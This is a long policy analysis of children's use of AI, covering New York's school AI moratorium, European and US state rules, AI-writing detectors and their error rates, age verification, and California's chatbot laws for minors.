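Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with a problem, getting it wrong and trying again, and that AI lets them skip this. The Turkish trial supports him, but only for ordinary chatbots and older students. Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor, described a Bronx class in which many students got the right answers from an AI mathematics tutor but few understood why, while their teacher was busy fixing technical problems. One class is weak evidence, but it showed the same gap between performance and understanding that the trial measured.

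A pause also gives a school system time to decide before the software becomes hard to remove. The campaign's supporters often compared AI with phones, which schools took more than a decade to restrict. State senator Jabari Brisport said that New York had "more than a decade of evidence" on the harm from smartphones and social media when it banned phones. He was glad not to wait that long with AI. But evidence that phones harm children does not show that school bans help them, and most of the good studies of bans came out after the laws had begun to spread.

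Mamdani compared AI with a kitchen, saying that a six-year-old is too young to use a stove but a 16-year-old is ready to learn. The comparison fits less well because many children start using AI long before 16. More than a third of American nine-year-olds have already used a chatbot or AI companion, many of them for some time and often without an adult present.

The critics' main point is that schools are the best place to learn to use AI, because a teacher can guide students and catch mistakes. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports this view among supporters of AI education. New York's two lessons a year add up to an hour and a half, or six hours over four years of high school. The policy provides none for younger students. The press release that describes the lessons as being for high schools also quotes one council member, Gale Brewer, praising the city for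 teaching AI literacy from kindergarten through eighth grade.

Schools can teach about AI even when students are banned from using it. Teacher-led use of screens is still allowed, so a sixth-grade teacher could show the class a chatbot's wrong answer on the board and ask students to find the error. The city could have required such a lesson in every middle school at very little risk, which would have answered much of the criticism.

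Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who now runs the anti-poverty charity Robin Hood, objected to a blanket ban "without exceptions". That overstates the city's ban, since teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and some students are exempt. But he is right that tools that give students quick feedback on their work will disappear from many classrooms. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* makes a related complaint, citing growing evidence on what happens when students use AI directly.

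Critics also fear that the moratorium will widen gaps between students. Two 12-year-olds might both use a chatbot at home, one with a mother who sets it up as a tutor and sits beside her, the other copying the answers. If their school used to teach them both to get hints instead of answers, the moratorium takes away the only guidance the second child had. Yet AI in class can also widen gaps. In the Sierra Leone trial the strongest students gained most, and in a poorly supervised classroom students might copy answers there too. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in New York.

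Some campaigners thought the policy was too weak and had wanted a two-year moratorium, tighter limits on staff and stronger protection for high school students. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that teenagers were extremely vulnerable because people use chatbots as free therapy. Her worry is well founded, but extending the moratorium to high schools would do little about teenagers' conversations with chatbots in the evening.

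### States that set part of the rule

New York's city rule may soon become a state one. Robert Carroll, who chairs the Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, said that he had introduced similar legislation and that the city was leading the way for the whole state. Three Assembly committees have since called a hearing on AI in schools. In News 12's *The future of AI in New York's schools*, Melinda Person, the president of the state teachers' union, called the present situation "the wild west", with companies selling whatever they can to a superintendent. Her union wants access to depend on a student's grade level.

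The state's next legislative session begins in January 2027, and the city's coalition reports in April. If legislators vote early in the session, they would copy the city's moratorium before seeing its first assessment. They could instead pay for a better evaluation or help smaller districts review software. Person complains about what companies can sell to a busy administrator, and shared expertise would address that problem more directly than a uniform ban.

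Most states that have acted on classroom AI have been less specific. Ohio's law, for example, only requires districts to have a policy. New York City's March draft, which left student use to teachers, would satisfy such a law, and so would its September moratorium, which prohibited AI use for two-thirds of the city's students. A requirement like this may get a reluctant superintendent to start the discussion, but it doesn't ensure that the policy is good or that students have heard of it.

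Florida requires a parent to opt in before a student may use the AI tools covered by its rule. The state sets the default, and parents can change it. This respects parents' authority over their own children better than a ban does, and a family can change its mind without waiting for a school board.

The effect of an opt-in rule depends heavily on how many families do not return the form. Suppose 20 families in a class of 30 return it and 18 agree. Only two families have refused, but 12 students cannot use the tool. The ten families who did not reply may include parents who work nights or do not read English well, and their children would miss out even though no one decided they should. The teacher must prepare a second version of the lesson or give up on AI, so a rule meant to offer a choice may work like a ban. Under an opt-out rule, the same answers would exclude two students.

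### Norway and Denmark

Norway's earlier advice on AI left the choice to local school owners, which are mostly municipalities for compulsory schooling. Since August 2026, a national near ban has applied in grades 1 to 7, roughly ages 6 to 13. Each year group has about 60,000 children, so the rule covers a little over 400,000. New York's local rule covers nearly 50% more children than that.

Norway was more patient about phones, for which it preferred a national recommendation to a binding rule. The near ban on AI will be harder to study than the phone rules that Abrahamsson compared. If all of Norway's primary schools now follow it, researchers will have no comparison schools at the same grade. They could still compare municipalities that had used AI widely with those that had hardly used it, if someone recorded each municipality's use before August.

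A national rule is easier to justify for 7-year-olds than for 15-year-olds. Few municipalities are likely to have a strong local reason for giving second-graders a chatbot, so a uniform rule overrides few differences in what they want and, in Oates's terms, the loss from uniformity is small. That loss would grow quickly if the government extended the rule to upper secondary schools, where AI has very different uses in a vocational media production programme and a Norwegian literature course.

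Denmark keeps the decision much closer to the classroom. Its national recommendations leave approval to school boards, on which elected parents hold most of the seats. The ministry can supply expertise that a school lacks, but people who know the children make the decision. Lakewood has a similar arrangement with its county for policing.

It also has weaknesses. A board of volunteers may meet only a few times a year, while a chatbot can change in a week. Two nearby schools may reach opposite conclusions, which matters little in art lessons but is a problem if their students later sit the same exam. Parents on a board can't inspect how a model was trained, so the board has to take the product's safety largely on trust. A country that lets boards decide how schools use AI therefore has more reason to regulate the products centrally.

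### What the EU AI Act does and does not cover

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies to Denmark's schools. The Act regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It places most of its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and some on the organisations that use them, including schools.

| Use of AI in education | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Inferring students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data | Bans it, except for medical or safety reasons |
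| Deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education they should receive, or detecting cheating during tests | Treats it as high-risk, with duties on testing, documentation and human oversight |
| Answering questions or helping with an essay | Requires the company to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| The age at which students may use AI in class, and for which tasks | Leaves it to the member states and their schools |

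The ban on reading emotions has applied since February 2025. It would stop a school from using cameras to check which students look bored. It does not cover a chatbot that guesses from typed messages that a girl is sad, because the messages are not biometric data.

The high-risk category includes systems that evaluate learning to steer what a student does next, so a tutor that marks each answer and then chooses the next exercise could fall within it. A provider of such a system would have to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. A public school would have to assess its effect on students' rights before using it. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they build a profile of a student.

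These categories are based on how much power a system has over a student's future. That power is a good reason to regulate an admissions algorithm strictly, but the categories are a poor guide to what helps students learn. If a company added automatic assessment to the guarded tutor from the Turkish trial, the tutor could face the heavier duties, while the ordinary chatbot that lowered exam results would face few as long as nobody used it to evaluate students.

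The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. Until they apply, a school choosing an assessment tool cannot assume that the provider has met them.

The Act's rule on detecting cheating refers to tests, so it may not cover software that is supposed to recognise AI writing in homework essays. A false accusation over homework can hurt a student just as badly, so schools have to protect students against that themselves.

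EU law leaves the content of teaching and the organisation of school systems to the member states. Estonia can therefore give its upper secondary students a chatbot while another member state keeps AI out of its classrooms, even though the EU's AI Act applies to the products in both.

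## Whether the phone record carries over to AI, and what schools can enforce

Many people who want AI out of classrooms argue that schools waited too long to restrict phones and should not repeat the mistake. State senator Jabari Brisport made this case for New York's moratorium. Three Dutch members of parliament wanted phones locked away partly because of AI in homework. American legislators sometimes address both subjects in one law. Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Utah's new law limits screen time and bars schools from using AI to grade students' work.

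### The argument from phones to AI

Friedler and Turner Lee (2025), in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI*, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument. They wanted schools to ban generative AI immediately for essays, homework, studying and coding projects, except in classes about AI itself. An argument of this kind needs four premises:

1. Phone rules work.
2. AI harms students in a similar way.
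3. Waiting for evidence costs more than acting early.
4. Schools can control AI as they control phones.

The record of school phone rules is good evidence that a school can reduce the use of a device during the day, but much weaker evidence that students then learn more. The largest American study of phone pouches, published in 2026, found that students used their phones less but that average test scores hardly changed. Friedler and Turner Lee had written that many districts were starting to see results, including better grades, which was a fair reading in November 2025, before that study came out.

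Opponents of bans have also drawn more from that study than it supports. Education Futures' *The tool was never the problem* takes it as a sign that phones had been covering up weak teaching, and that schools are making the same mistake with AI by tightening control instead of redesigning lessons. But the study compared schools with and without pouches, and did not test whether poor lessons explained the flat scores.

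### Distraction and doing the work

A phone mostly harms learning by distracting a student from the lesson. AI can harm learning while the student appears to be working hard, because it can do the work for her. In summer 2026, researchers gave 180 assignments, half of them maths problem sets and half humanities essays, to AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, AI Mode completed every assignment in a form that a student could hand in.

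Friedler, who teaches computer science, has seen students who relied on AI coding tools in their introductory courses reach a harder course and not know how to begin. One professor's impression is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the Turkish trial, in which students did worse on an exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot.

The same trial also shows a limit of the comparison with phones. The guarded tutor used the same model with different instructions and did no such damage. A phone can be useful in a lesson too, but few people would expect a change of settings to make it teach algebra. Friedler and Turner Lee accept that they don't know whether some uses of AI help students learn.

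| | Phones | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a teacher can see | An object on the desk or in a hand | Finished text, or one feature of a program the class needs |
| Where the use takes place | In lessons and breaks, as far as school rules are concerned | Often at home, on homework |
| Main risk to learning | Distraction | The student skips the thinking |
| Possible benefit to learning | Occasional use for a task | Hints, practice and quick feedback |
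| What a study should measure | Attention, test scores, well-being | What students can do later without AI, and how well they use it |

Researchers who study AI therefore can't simply use the same outcome measures as the phone studies. Homework marks might rise after a school allows AI even if its students are learning less. Some harms would not appear in marks. In Common Sense Media's tests, 214 prompts described a crisis or symptoms serious enough to call for referral to a hotline or a doctor. AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, gave such a referral only 58% of the time.

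### What waiting costs

Friedler and Turner Lee argue that education is too important to wait for conclusive research. They are right that a school can act without proof. Suppose a chatbot would lower a class's test score by 8 points if harmful and raise it by 4 points if helpful. Banning it is the better choice if the chance of harm is above one in three. If the possible gain were also 8 points, the chance of harm would have to be above one in two to justify a ban. A school still has to roughly estimate the chance of harm and the possible gain, and the answer will differ between a chatbot that writes essays and a tutor that gives hints.

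This calculation assumes that the ban stops students from using AI. If they do half of their AI schoolwork on their own devices and continue, a school ban prevents only about half of the harm, and students lose whatever they were learning from the supervised half.

A ban that lasts "until we know" can also delay finding out. If every school stopped all student use, researchers would have no classrooms in which to compare tools. New York has kept some classrooms open to researchers through its high school pilots, but it has none for younger students and has to rely on trials elsewhere for that age group.

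Both sides also appeal to equality. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that children from better-off families would learn to use AI anyway and poor children would suffer. Friedler and Turner Lee answer that poor children deserve equal protection too, and point out that schools in wealthy parts of Silicon Valley restricted phones long before most others did. Who is right depends on the tool, because a poor child loses something if her school takes away a good AI tutor but not if it takes away a program that was writing her essays.

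### AI in the search box

The argument that the phone record carries over to AI is weakest in assuming that schools can control AI as they control phones. A school needs only boxes and some determined staff to lock up phones, but it often needs the software company's cooperation to remove AI from its laptops.

Google Search is the clearest case. Common Sense Media tested consumer accounts and reported that neither AI Overview nor AI Mode could be turned off. New York later disabled AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot on students' Chromebooks, but *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) reports that AI Overview was still appearing two months into the city's moratorium. A 10-year-old who looked up volcanoes could get an AI answer at the top of the page, even though her school system had banned AI use for students her age.

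The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* reported that Google called the Common Sense Media tests "narrow and ambiguous" but confirmed that school accounts got the same AI as everyone else.

Companies can also add AI to a product that a school already uses. In August 2026, Google turned on a Gemini tab by default "for teachers and students of all ages" in Google Classroom, where teachers set and collect work (Google, 2026). The tab appeared only in districts that had already given students some access to Gemini, and administrators could switch it off. Google had announced the change in June. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, still learned of it from a news story.

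Other companies choose different defaults. Microsoft's Copilot is switched off for school students, and a district can turn it on only for those aged 13 or over. Administrators therefore have to track each company's settings and notice when they change. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells online safety services to schools, compared the job to "whack-a-mole". She has a commercial interest in saying so, but Martin's experience supports her.

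Once a school turns on an AI tool, it may have little control over how students use it. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney warned that students could easily leave Gemini's guided learning mode. Torney also warned that administrators could not stop students from discussing personal or emotional problems with Gemini, so a school that approves it as a study aid may also be giving students a chatbot to confide in.

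On 3 November, Google announced that its AI tools would be off for school students unless an administrator enabled them. But CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reported that schools that decline AI in search will also lose Google Search. The change takes effect early in 2027. Google said the change gives schools more choice because they can turn on Gemini, its notebook tool and Search separately. Mayor Mamdani accused the company of using monopoly power to force AI into schools.

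Google says search and AI are too deeply integrated to separate. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, replied that the search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt out of AI and that Google could do the same for children. Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee, offered another explanation in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Google had just won two court cases in which the judge treated Search and AI as one product, and an off switch for schools might undermine that. Antitrust experts told NPR they were not entirely convinced.

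Los Angeles showed that a district can at least hide Google's AI summaries. Parents complained about AI Overview at a committee meeting on Friday 13 November, and by Monday it was gone from the district's devices. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that the district was probably using another company's software to remove it. Officials called the step temporary. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, said Google was trying to hold districts "hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

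Switching to another company would be slow. New York's schools have 1.3 million Chromebooks, and teachers assign much of their students' work through Google Classroom. Naveed Hasan, who sits on the panel that votes on the city's education contracts, suggested writing contracts that stop a company from changing software without permission after the city has bought it. Such a term would help any district with enough buying power to insist on it.

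### What a filter reaches

Most school blocks rely on web filters, which check each address a student requests against a list of forbidden sites or categories. Filters work well for a chatbot with its own website, but less well when the AI is part of a page or program that students need, such as a search engine, a word processor or a reading course. Turning off generative AI across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026).

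A filter's reach depends on where the school installs it. A filter on the school's wi-fi covers any device connected to it, but only on school grounds. One on a school laptop or student account can also work at home. The blog post *Three Years to Adopt, One Summer to Undo* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles filter also covers a student's own laptop while she is signed in to her district profile. None of these filters covers her phone at home.

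Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, says that schools can't control students' AI use off campus. Even on campus, blocking AI does little if students can use their phones, so phone rules can help enforce AI rules, an effect the phone studies did not measure. Martin keeps Gemini off at his school because his teachers have not been trained to use it, but he says nearly all his students already have it on their phones.

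Filters are still worth having, although they do very little to stop students using AI for homework. They keep the school from giving a chatbot to a 7-year-old, who may not have a phone, and they let a teacher run a laptop lesson without checking 30 screens for the same few websites.

### How often students break the rules

Surveys show widespread use of AI for schoolwork but give little information about rule-breaking. In the spring 2026 survey on schoolwork, 30% of teenagers had not used AI and 23% said their school banned it, so every student under a ban could have been obeying it.

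In the same survey, 26 of every 44 AI users who had run into a block turned to their own device. The block stopped at most the other 18, some of whom may have found help from AI in another way. These figures leave out students whom a block put off from using AI at all, so blocks may work better than this suggests.

Switching to a personal device is also not always against the rules. A student in Los Angeles who finds chatbots blocked at school and uses one at home may be breaking her teacher's rule, or no rule at all. A better survey would ask students what their teacher allowed for their last assignment and what they then did.

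Teachers suspect a good deal of misuse. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports an NPR/Ipsos poll in which 55% of teachers said that students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 57% said that AI made it harder to judge what students knew. More than half also said that their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI. The poll does not measure how often students break rules, but difficulty judging what students know is a problem for teachers even when students follow the rules.

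Many teachers are using AI while working out for themselves how to handle it. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that 85% of surveyed teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school.

### What a detector can prove

Some schools try to enforce homework rules with AI-writing detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Developers train many of them on large collections of both kinds of writing. Some detectors also measure how predictable the words are, because AI models tend to produce predictable text. A student who writes in her second language may also use common words and simple sentences, so a detector can wrongly flag her work as AI-written.

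In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

The best detectors have improved since then. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and a free one. The best, Pangram, could catch nearly all the AI texts while wrongly flagging at most one human text in 200. The free one did much worse. But the test texts included news articles, reviews and CVs, not children's homework, and companies have since replaced the models that wrote the AI texts. A school should ask for results on essays like those its students write, with separate figures for students who are still learning English.

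Even a fairly accurate AI detector can wrongly flag many students. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 100 of the essays. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 80 students who used AI and 45 who didn't. That means 36% of the 125 flagged students did nothing wrong. The detector will also miss 20 students who used AI.

The 5% error rate is the chance that the detector flags an honest essay. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs to know the chance that it is honest, which is 36% in this example and depends heavily on how many students cheat.

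| AI essays among 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Guilty students flagged | Innocent students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 300 | 5% | 240 | 35 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80 | 4 or 5 | 5% |

A flag from the same detector is more likely to be wrong in a school where fewer students cheat. This is awkward for a head teacher who buys a detector as a precaution, without any particular reason to think her students cheat.

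An average error rate can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose students who are learning English wrote 90 of the 900 honest essays, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of theirs but only about 3% of the others. That is 18 essays by English learners and 27 by everyone else. The total is still 45, so the supplier can truthfully report an error rate of 5%, even though English learners wrote 10% of the honest essays and 40% of those wrongly flagged.

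The risk also builds up over a year. If a student writes 20 honest essays and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, she has a 64% chance of at least one. If the chance per essay is 0.5%, her risk is still almost 10%. These figures assume that each essay's result is independent of the others, but a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once will probably do so again, so the same few students are likely to face repeated accusations.

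A detector's score also cannot show how a student used AI. Many schools allow AI for comments on a draft but not for writing it. If a detector flags an essay, the teacher still does not know whether the student had AI write it or wrote it herself and then revised it with permitted help.

A flag can reasonably lead to a conversation. Suppose the teacher talks to each of the 125 flagged students for five minutes, and that 90% of those who wrote their own essay can explain it, compared with 20% of those who did not. About 64 guilty students and four or five innocent ones would fail to explain their work, so the share of suspected students who are innocent would drop from 36% to about 7%. The conversations would take more than ten hours. The percentages are invented, and a shy student might explain her own work badly, so the school would still need to let her appeal.

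### Moving the work into the classroom

If a conversation about the essay is better evidence than the detector's score, a school can make such conversations part of its assessment and do without the detector. Students could plan an essay at home, with AI if the teacher allows it, and write it in class by hand or on a locked-down laptop. Or they could write it at home and answer a few questions about it afterwards. Education Futures similarly recommends that schools assess students' process, reasoning and judgement as well as the finished product.

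The teacher then has to police only what happens in front of her, much as with a phone rule. Students also have less reason to let AI do their homework if they will soon have to write or talk about the same subject without it.

A teacher with 120 students who talks to each of them for five minutes about an assignment spends ten hours on it. She could instead pick one student in five at random, which would take two hours and still give everyone a reason to prepare. If each class has 144 English lessons a year and writes four essays under supervision, with two lessons for each, the essays take up eight lessons, or about 6% of the total. Students practise writing in those lessons, but the teacher has less time for discussion and reading.

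Some work, such as researching a local river or revising a short story, takes weeks, and a school that marked only timed writing would stop rewarding that kind of patience. Timed writing is also harder for some students with dyslexia, and oral questions are harder for some who are anxious or still learning English. These students need extra time or another format, which the school should arrange before the assessment.

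Schools could also stop marking homework, which would remove the incentive to cheat for a grade. But students could still use AI to finish sooner, and may learn less. A short quiz in class on the homework would give them a better reason to do the thinking themselves.

Teachers are better placed than a ministry to make most of these choices. They know how their students usually write and can notice when an essay doesn't sound like the student who submitted it. They can allow AI for brainstorming in history, forbid it for a translation exercise, and change the next assignment if the last one went badly. A ministry that wrote a single homework rule for every subject would still have to rely on teachers to notice breaches, and it would know much less about what each task was for.

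A teacher may also unfairly suspect a quiet student of cheating because her essay is unexpectedly good. Teachers in the same school may set very different rules, which confuses students who have six teachers. A school can limit both problems by agreeing on a few labels for assignments, such as "no AI" or "AI for feedback only", and having a second teacher review any accusation.

When universities compare students from different schools, ministries and exam boards still have to decide how much of a final grade comes from supervised work. If one school marks essays written at home and another marks essays written in class, the same grade may mean different things. A ministry can also forbid schools to punish a student on a detector's score alone, and pay for the time teachers spend questioning students orally. Both measures would support teachers' judgement without telling them which assignments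 to set.

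## Rules on chatbots themselves: laws, age checks and company controls

A teacher can have students write their essays in class, but she cannot change what a chatbot tells them outside school hours. An AI company offers much the same product to every community and does not disclose the details of how it trains it. A school can refuse to buy the product but has little power to change its design.

Schools are also unlikely to see the most serious reported harms. California named a chatbot law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawsuit, he first used the chatbot for schoolwork and later confided in it. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

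Such cases are too rare for one school to learn from. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a school where 600 students used ChatGPT, the same rate would mean about one student a week, and the school probably wouldn't know who it was. Across all of ChatGPT's users, it implied more than a million people a week, so only the company has enough conversations to find out which replies make things worse.

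### What companies have done themselves

The table shows the main controls for minors that five companies had announced by early 2026.

| Company | Who may use the chatbot | What changes for minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | People aged 13 and over | Stricter content limits; a parent with a linked account can set quiet hours and switch off memory, voice and image generation |
| Character.AI | Adults only for open-ended chat, since November 2025 | Under-18s can still make stories and videos with characters |
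| Meta | Teenagers can use the general assistant | A pause in teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version is ready |
| Google (Gemini) | Under-13s need an account that a parent manages | Parents can switch Gemini off |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Adults only | The company closes accounts that it finds belong to minors |

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a teenager accepts a parent's invitation to link accounts. The parent cannot read the teenager's conversations, but if OpenAI's software detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent.

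Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, tested these controls in October 2025. He got around them in about five minutes by logging out and making a new account. An alert about a worrying test conversation took about a day to arrive. OpenAI may have sped up the alerts since then.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers who wanted mental health support. The chatbots often responded well to explicit mentions of self-harm but missed warning signs spread over a long conversation. Companies have replaced those models, so the ratings may be out of date, but tests that use single prompts would still miss this kind of failure.

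Parental controls also work only if parents turn them on. In January 2024 Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and about 200,000 parents used its controls. Parents may worry more about chatbots, but if nearly as few use the controls, the default settings will matter much more than the optional ones.

### Finding out who is a child

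Asking for a birth date is the easiest way to identify minors, but a child can invent one. Identity documents are more reliable, though they reveal far more than a person's age. Software can estimate age from a selfie, but it makes the most mistakes near the age limit.

OpenAI began using another method, age prediction, in January 2026. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is, when it is active and what age the user gave. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the limits for minors. An adult can lift these limits by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company.

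The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and the software also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. The company would restrict 88,000 minors, miss 12,000 and wrongly restrict 45,000 adults. It could catch more minors by setting a stricter threshold, but more adults would have to choose between a limited chatbot and a face scan.

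Privacy groups have good reason to worry about that choice. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a customer service contractor. Some of those users had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age.

California is trying to avoid a separate age check for every app. Its Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Apps then receive only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. A father who enters his daughter's real age when he sets up her phone protects her in every app that uses the bracket. But the act, as passed in 2025, did not require the operating system to check the answer, so a 12-year-old who sets up her own phone can claim to be 30.

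Web browsers may not supply this signal. For browser users, the state's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimates, government identification or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but not a birth date the user types in. A false birth date could therefore work on a phone but not on a laptop.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers an optional "child flag", which a parent would switch on once for each device. She wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Adults would not have to prove their age under this system, but the flag would not protect children whose parents had never heard of it.

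### California's two chatbot laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its successor, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law"), on 10 September 2026. Both laws define a companion chatbot by its abilities, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong therefore expect Adam's Law to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

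| | SB 243, in force now | Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra rules apply when the company knows that a user is a minor | The company must determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were minors |
| Time | A reminder to take a break every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| Memory and notifications | No rule | Off by default, with some exceptions for memory from age 16 |
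| Behaviour towards minors | Measures against sexually explicit content | Also measures against simulated romance, claims to be conscious, excessive flattery and encouraging children to hide their use |
| Before release | No duty to assess risks to children | A documented assessment of the risks to children |

A parent can change the default settings only through a linked account. The law also requires companies to let parents block access completely for a child under 16, but not for 16- and 17-year-olds. This fits the UN convention's principle that parents' control should loosen as a child matures.

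The time limits are weaker than they sound. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the two-hour limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a teenager could use three companies' chatbots for two hours each. It also sets no minimum length for the break between one-hour sessions.

It is unclear whether shorter sessions would help. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 adults used different versions of ChatGPT. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. A trial that randomly assigned time limits to teenagers would be more useful to legislators.

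When a company concludes that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it can comply with the law by either alerting a parent whose account is linked or offering the child a quick connection to a crisis line. Lecher reported that companies would have to alert parents, which omits the second option. A company should not notify the parent if that would put the child in serious danger. If it learns that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

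Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of these duties and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, so a single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue over violations of the main safety duties.

Large companies will need an independent child safety audit by 2029 and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small companies a large expense, but it probably also covers many services made specifically for companionship.

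Children may have less protection for the first half of 2027. Adam's Law removes the old rules for minors on break reminders and sexually explicit content in January, but its replacements do not apply until July. The suicide and self-harm protocol for all users stays in force throughout. Unless another statute covers break reminders and sexually explicit content for minors, California will have to rely on its more general laws during those months.

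The definitions in Adam's Law exempt colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use, but include no such exemption for schools. A district that gives students a general-purpose chatbot may therefore need legal advice on whether it counts as an operator under the law.

Newsom signed 12 other child safety bills that day, including a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16. A year earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have kept minors off chatbots unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). Adam's Law requires reasonable measures instead of a guarantee. Companies probably can't promise more than that, because chatbots generate each reply as they go.

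### Fifteen states with chatbot laws

Other states have moved quickly. In late August 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed enacted chatbot laws in 15 states, including Colorado, Georgia, Nebraska and Washington. A later update by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reported that Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%.

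Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, compared 12 chatbot laws and found that each had a few duties towards all users and further duties towards minors. The general duties usually cover telling people that they are talking to AI and responding to signs of self-harm. The duties towards minors include limits on sexual content and manipulation.

Some differences between state chatbot laws are easy for companies to handle, though companies complain about having to follow different laws in different states. For example, Washington requires chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not human, while Idaho requires it every three hours. A company that reminds all minors every hour complies with both requirements.

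Differences in which products the laws cover are harder to deal with. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate almost any public chatbot that mainly simulates human conversation, while other states regulate a narrower group. A homework helper could therefore be regulated in one state but not in another.

A company may find it cheapest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. If that state is California, its rules would shape the chatbot that a child in Texas uses, although her parents cannot vote for California's legislature. The rules might make her safer, but if they are bad they could harm her too. This spillover is an argument for a national law.

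### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress could use preemption to replace some or all of these laws. A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, but a ceiling would not. For example, if Congress required chatbots only to tell children they are talking to an AI, California could keep its one-hour session rule under a floor. A court would probably strike that rule down under a ceiling.

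Four federal bills would regulate children's use of chatbots in quite different ways.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for chatbots | Introduced in October 2025; had not passed either chamber |
| CHATBOT Act | Let parents set time limits and privacy settings, and disable rewards and notifications | Passed a Senate committee |
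| SAFE KIDS Act | Require risk assessments, yearly child safety audits and alerts to parents, and ban advertising to children | Referred to a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, among many other online safety rules | Passed the House in June 2026 |

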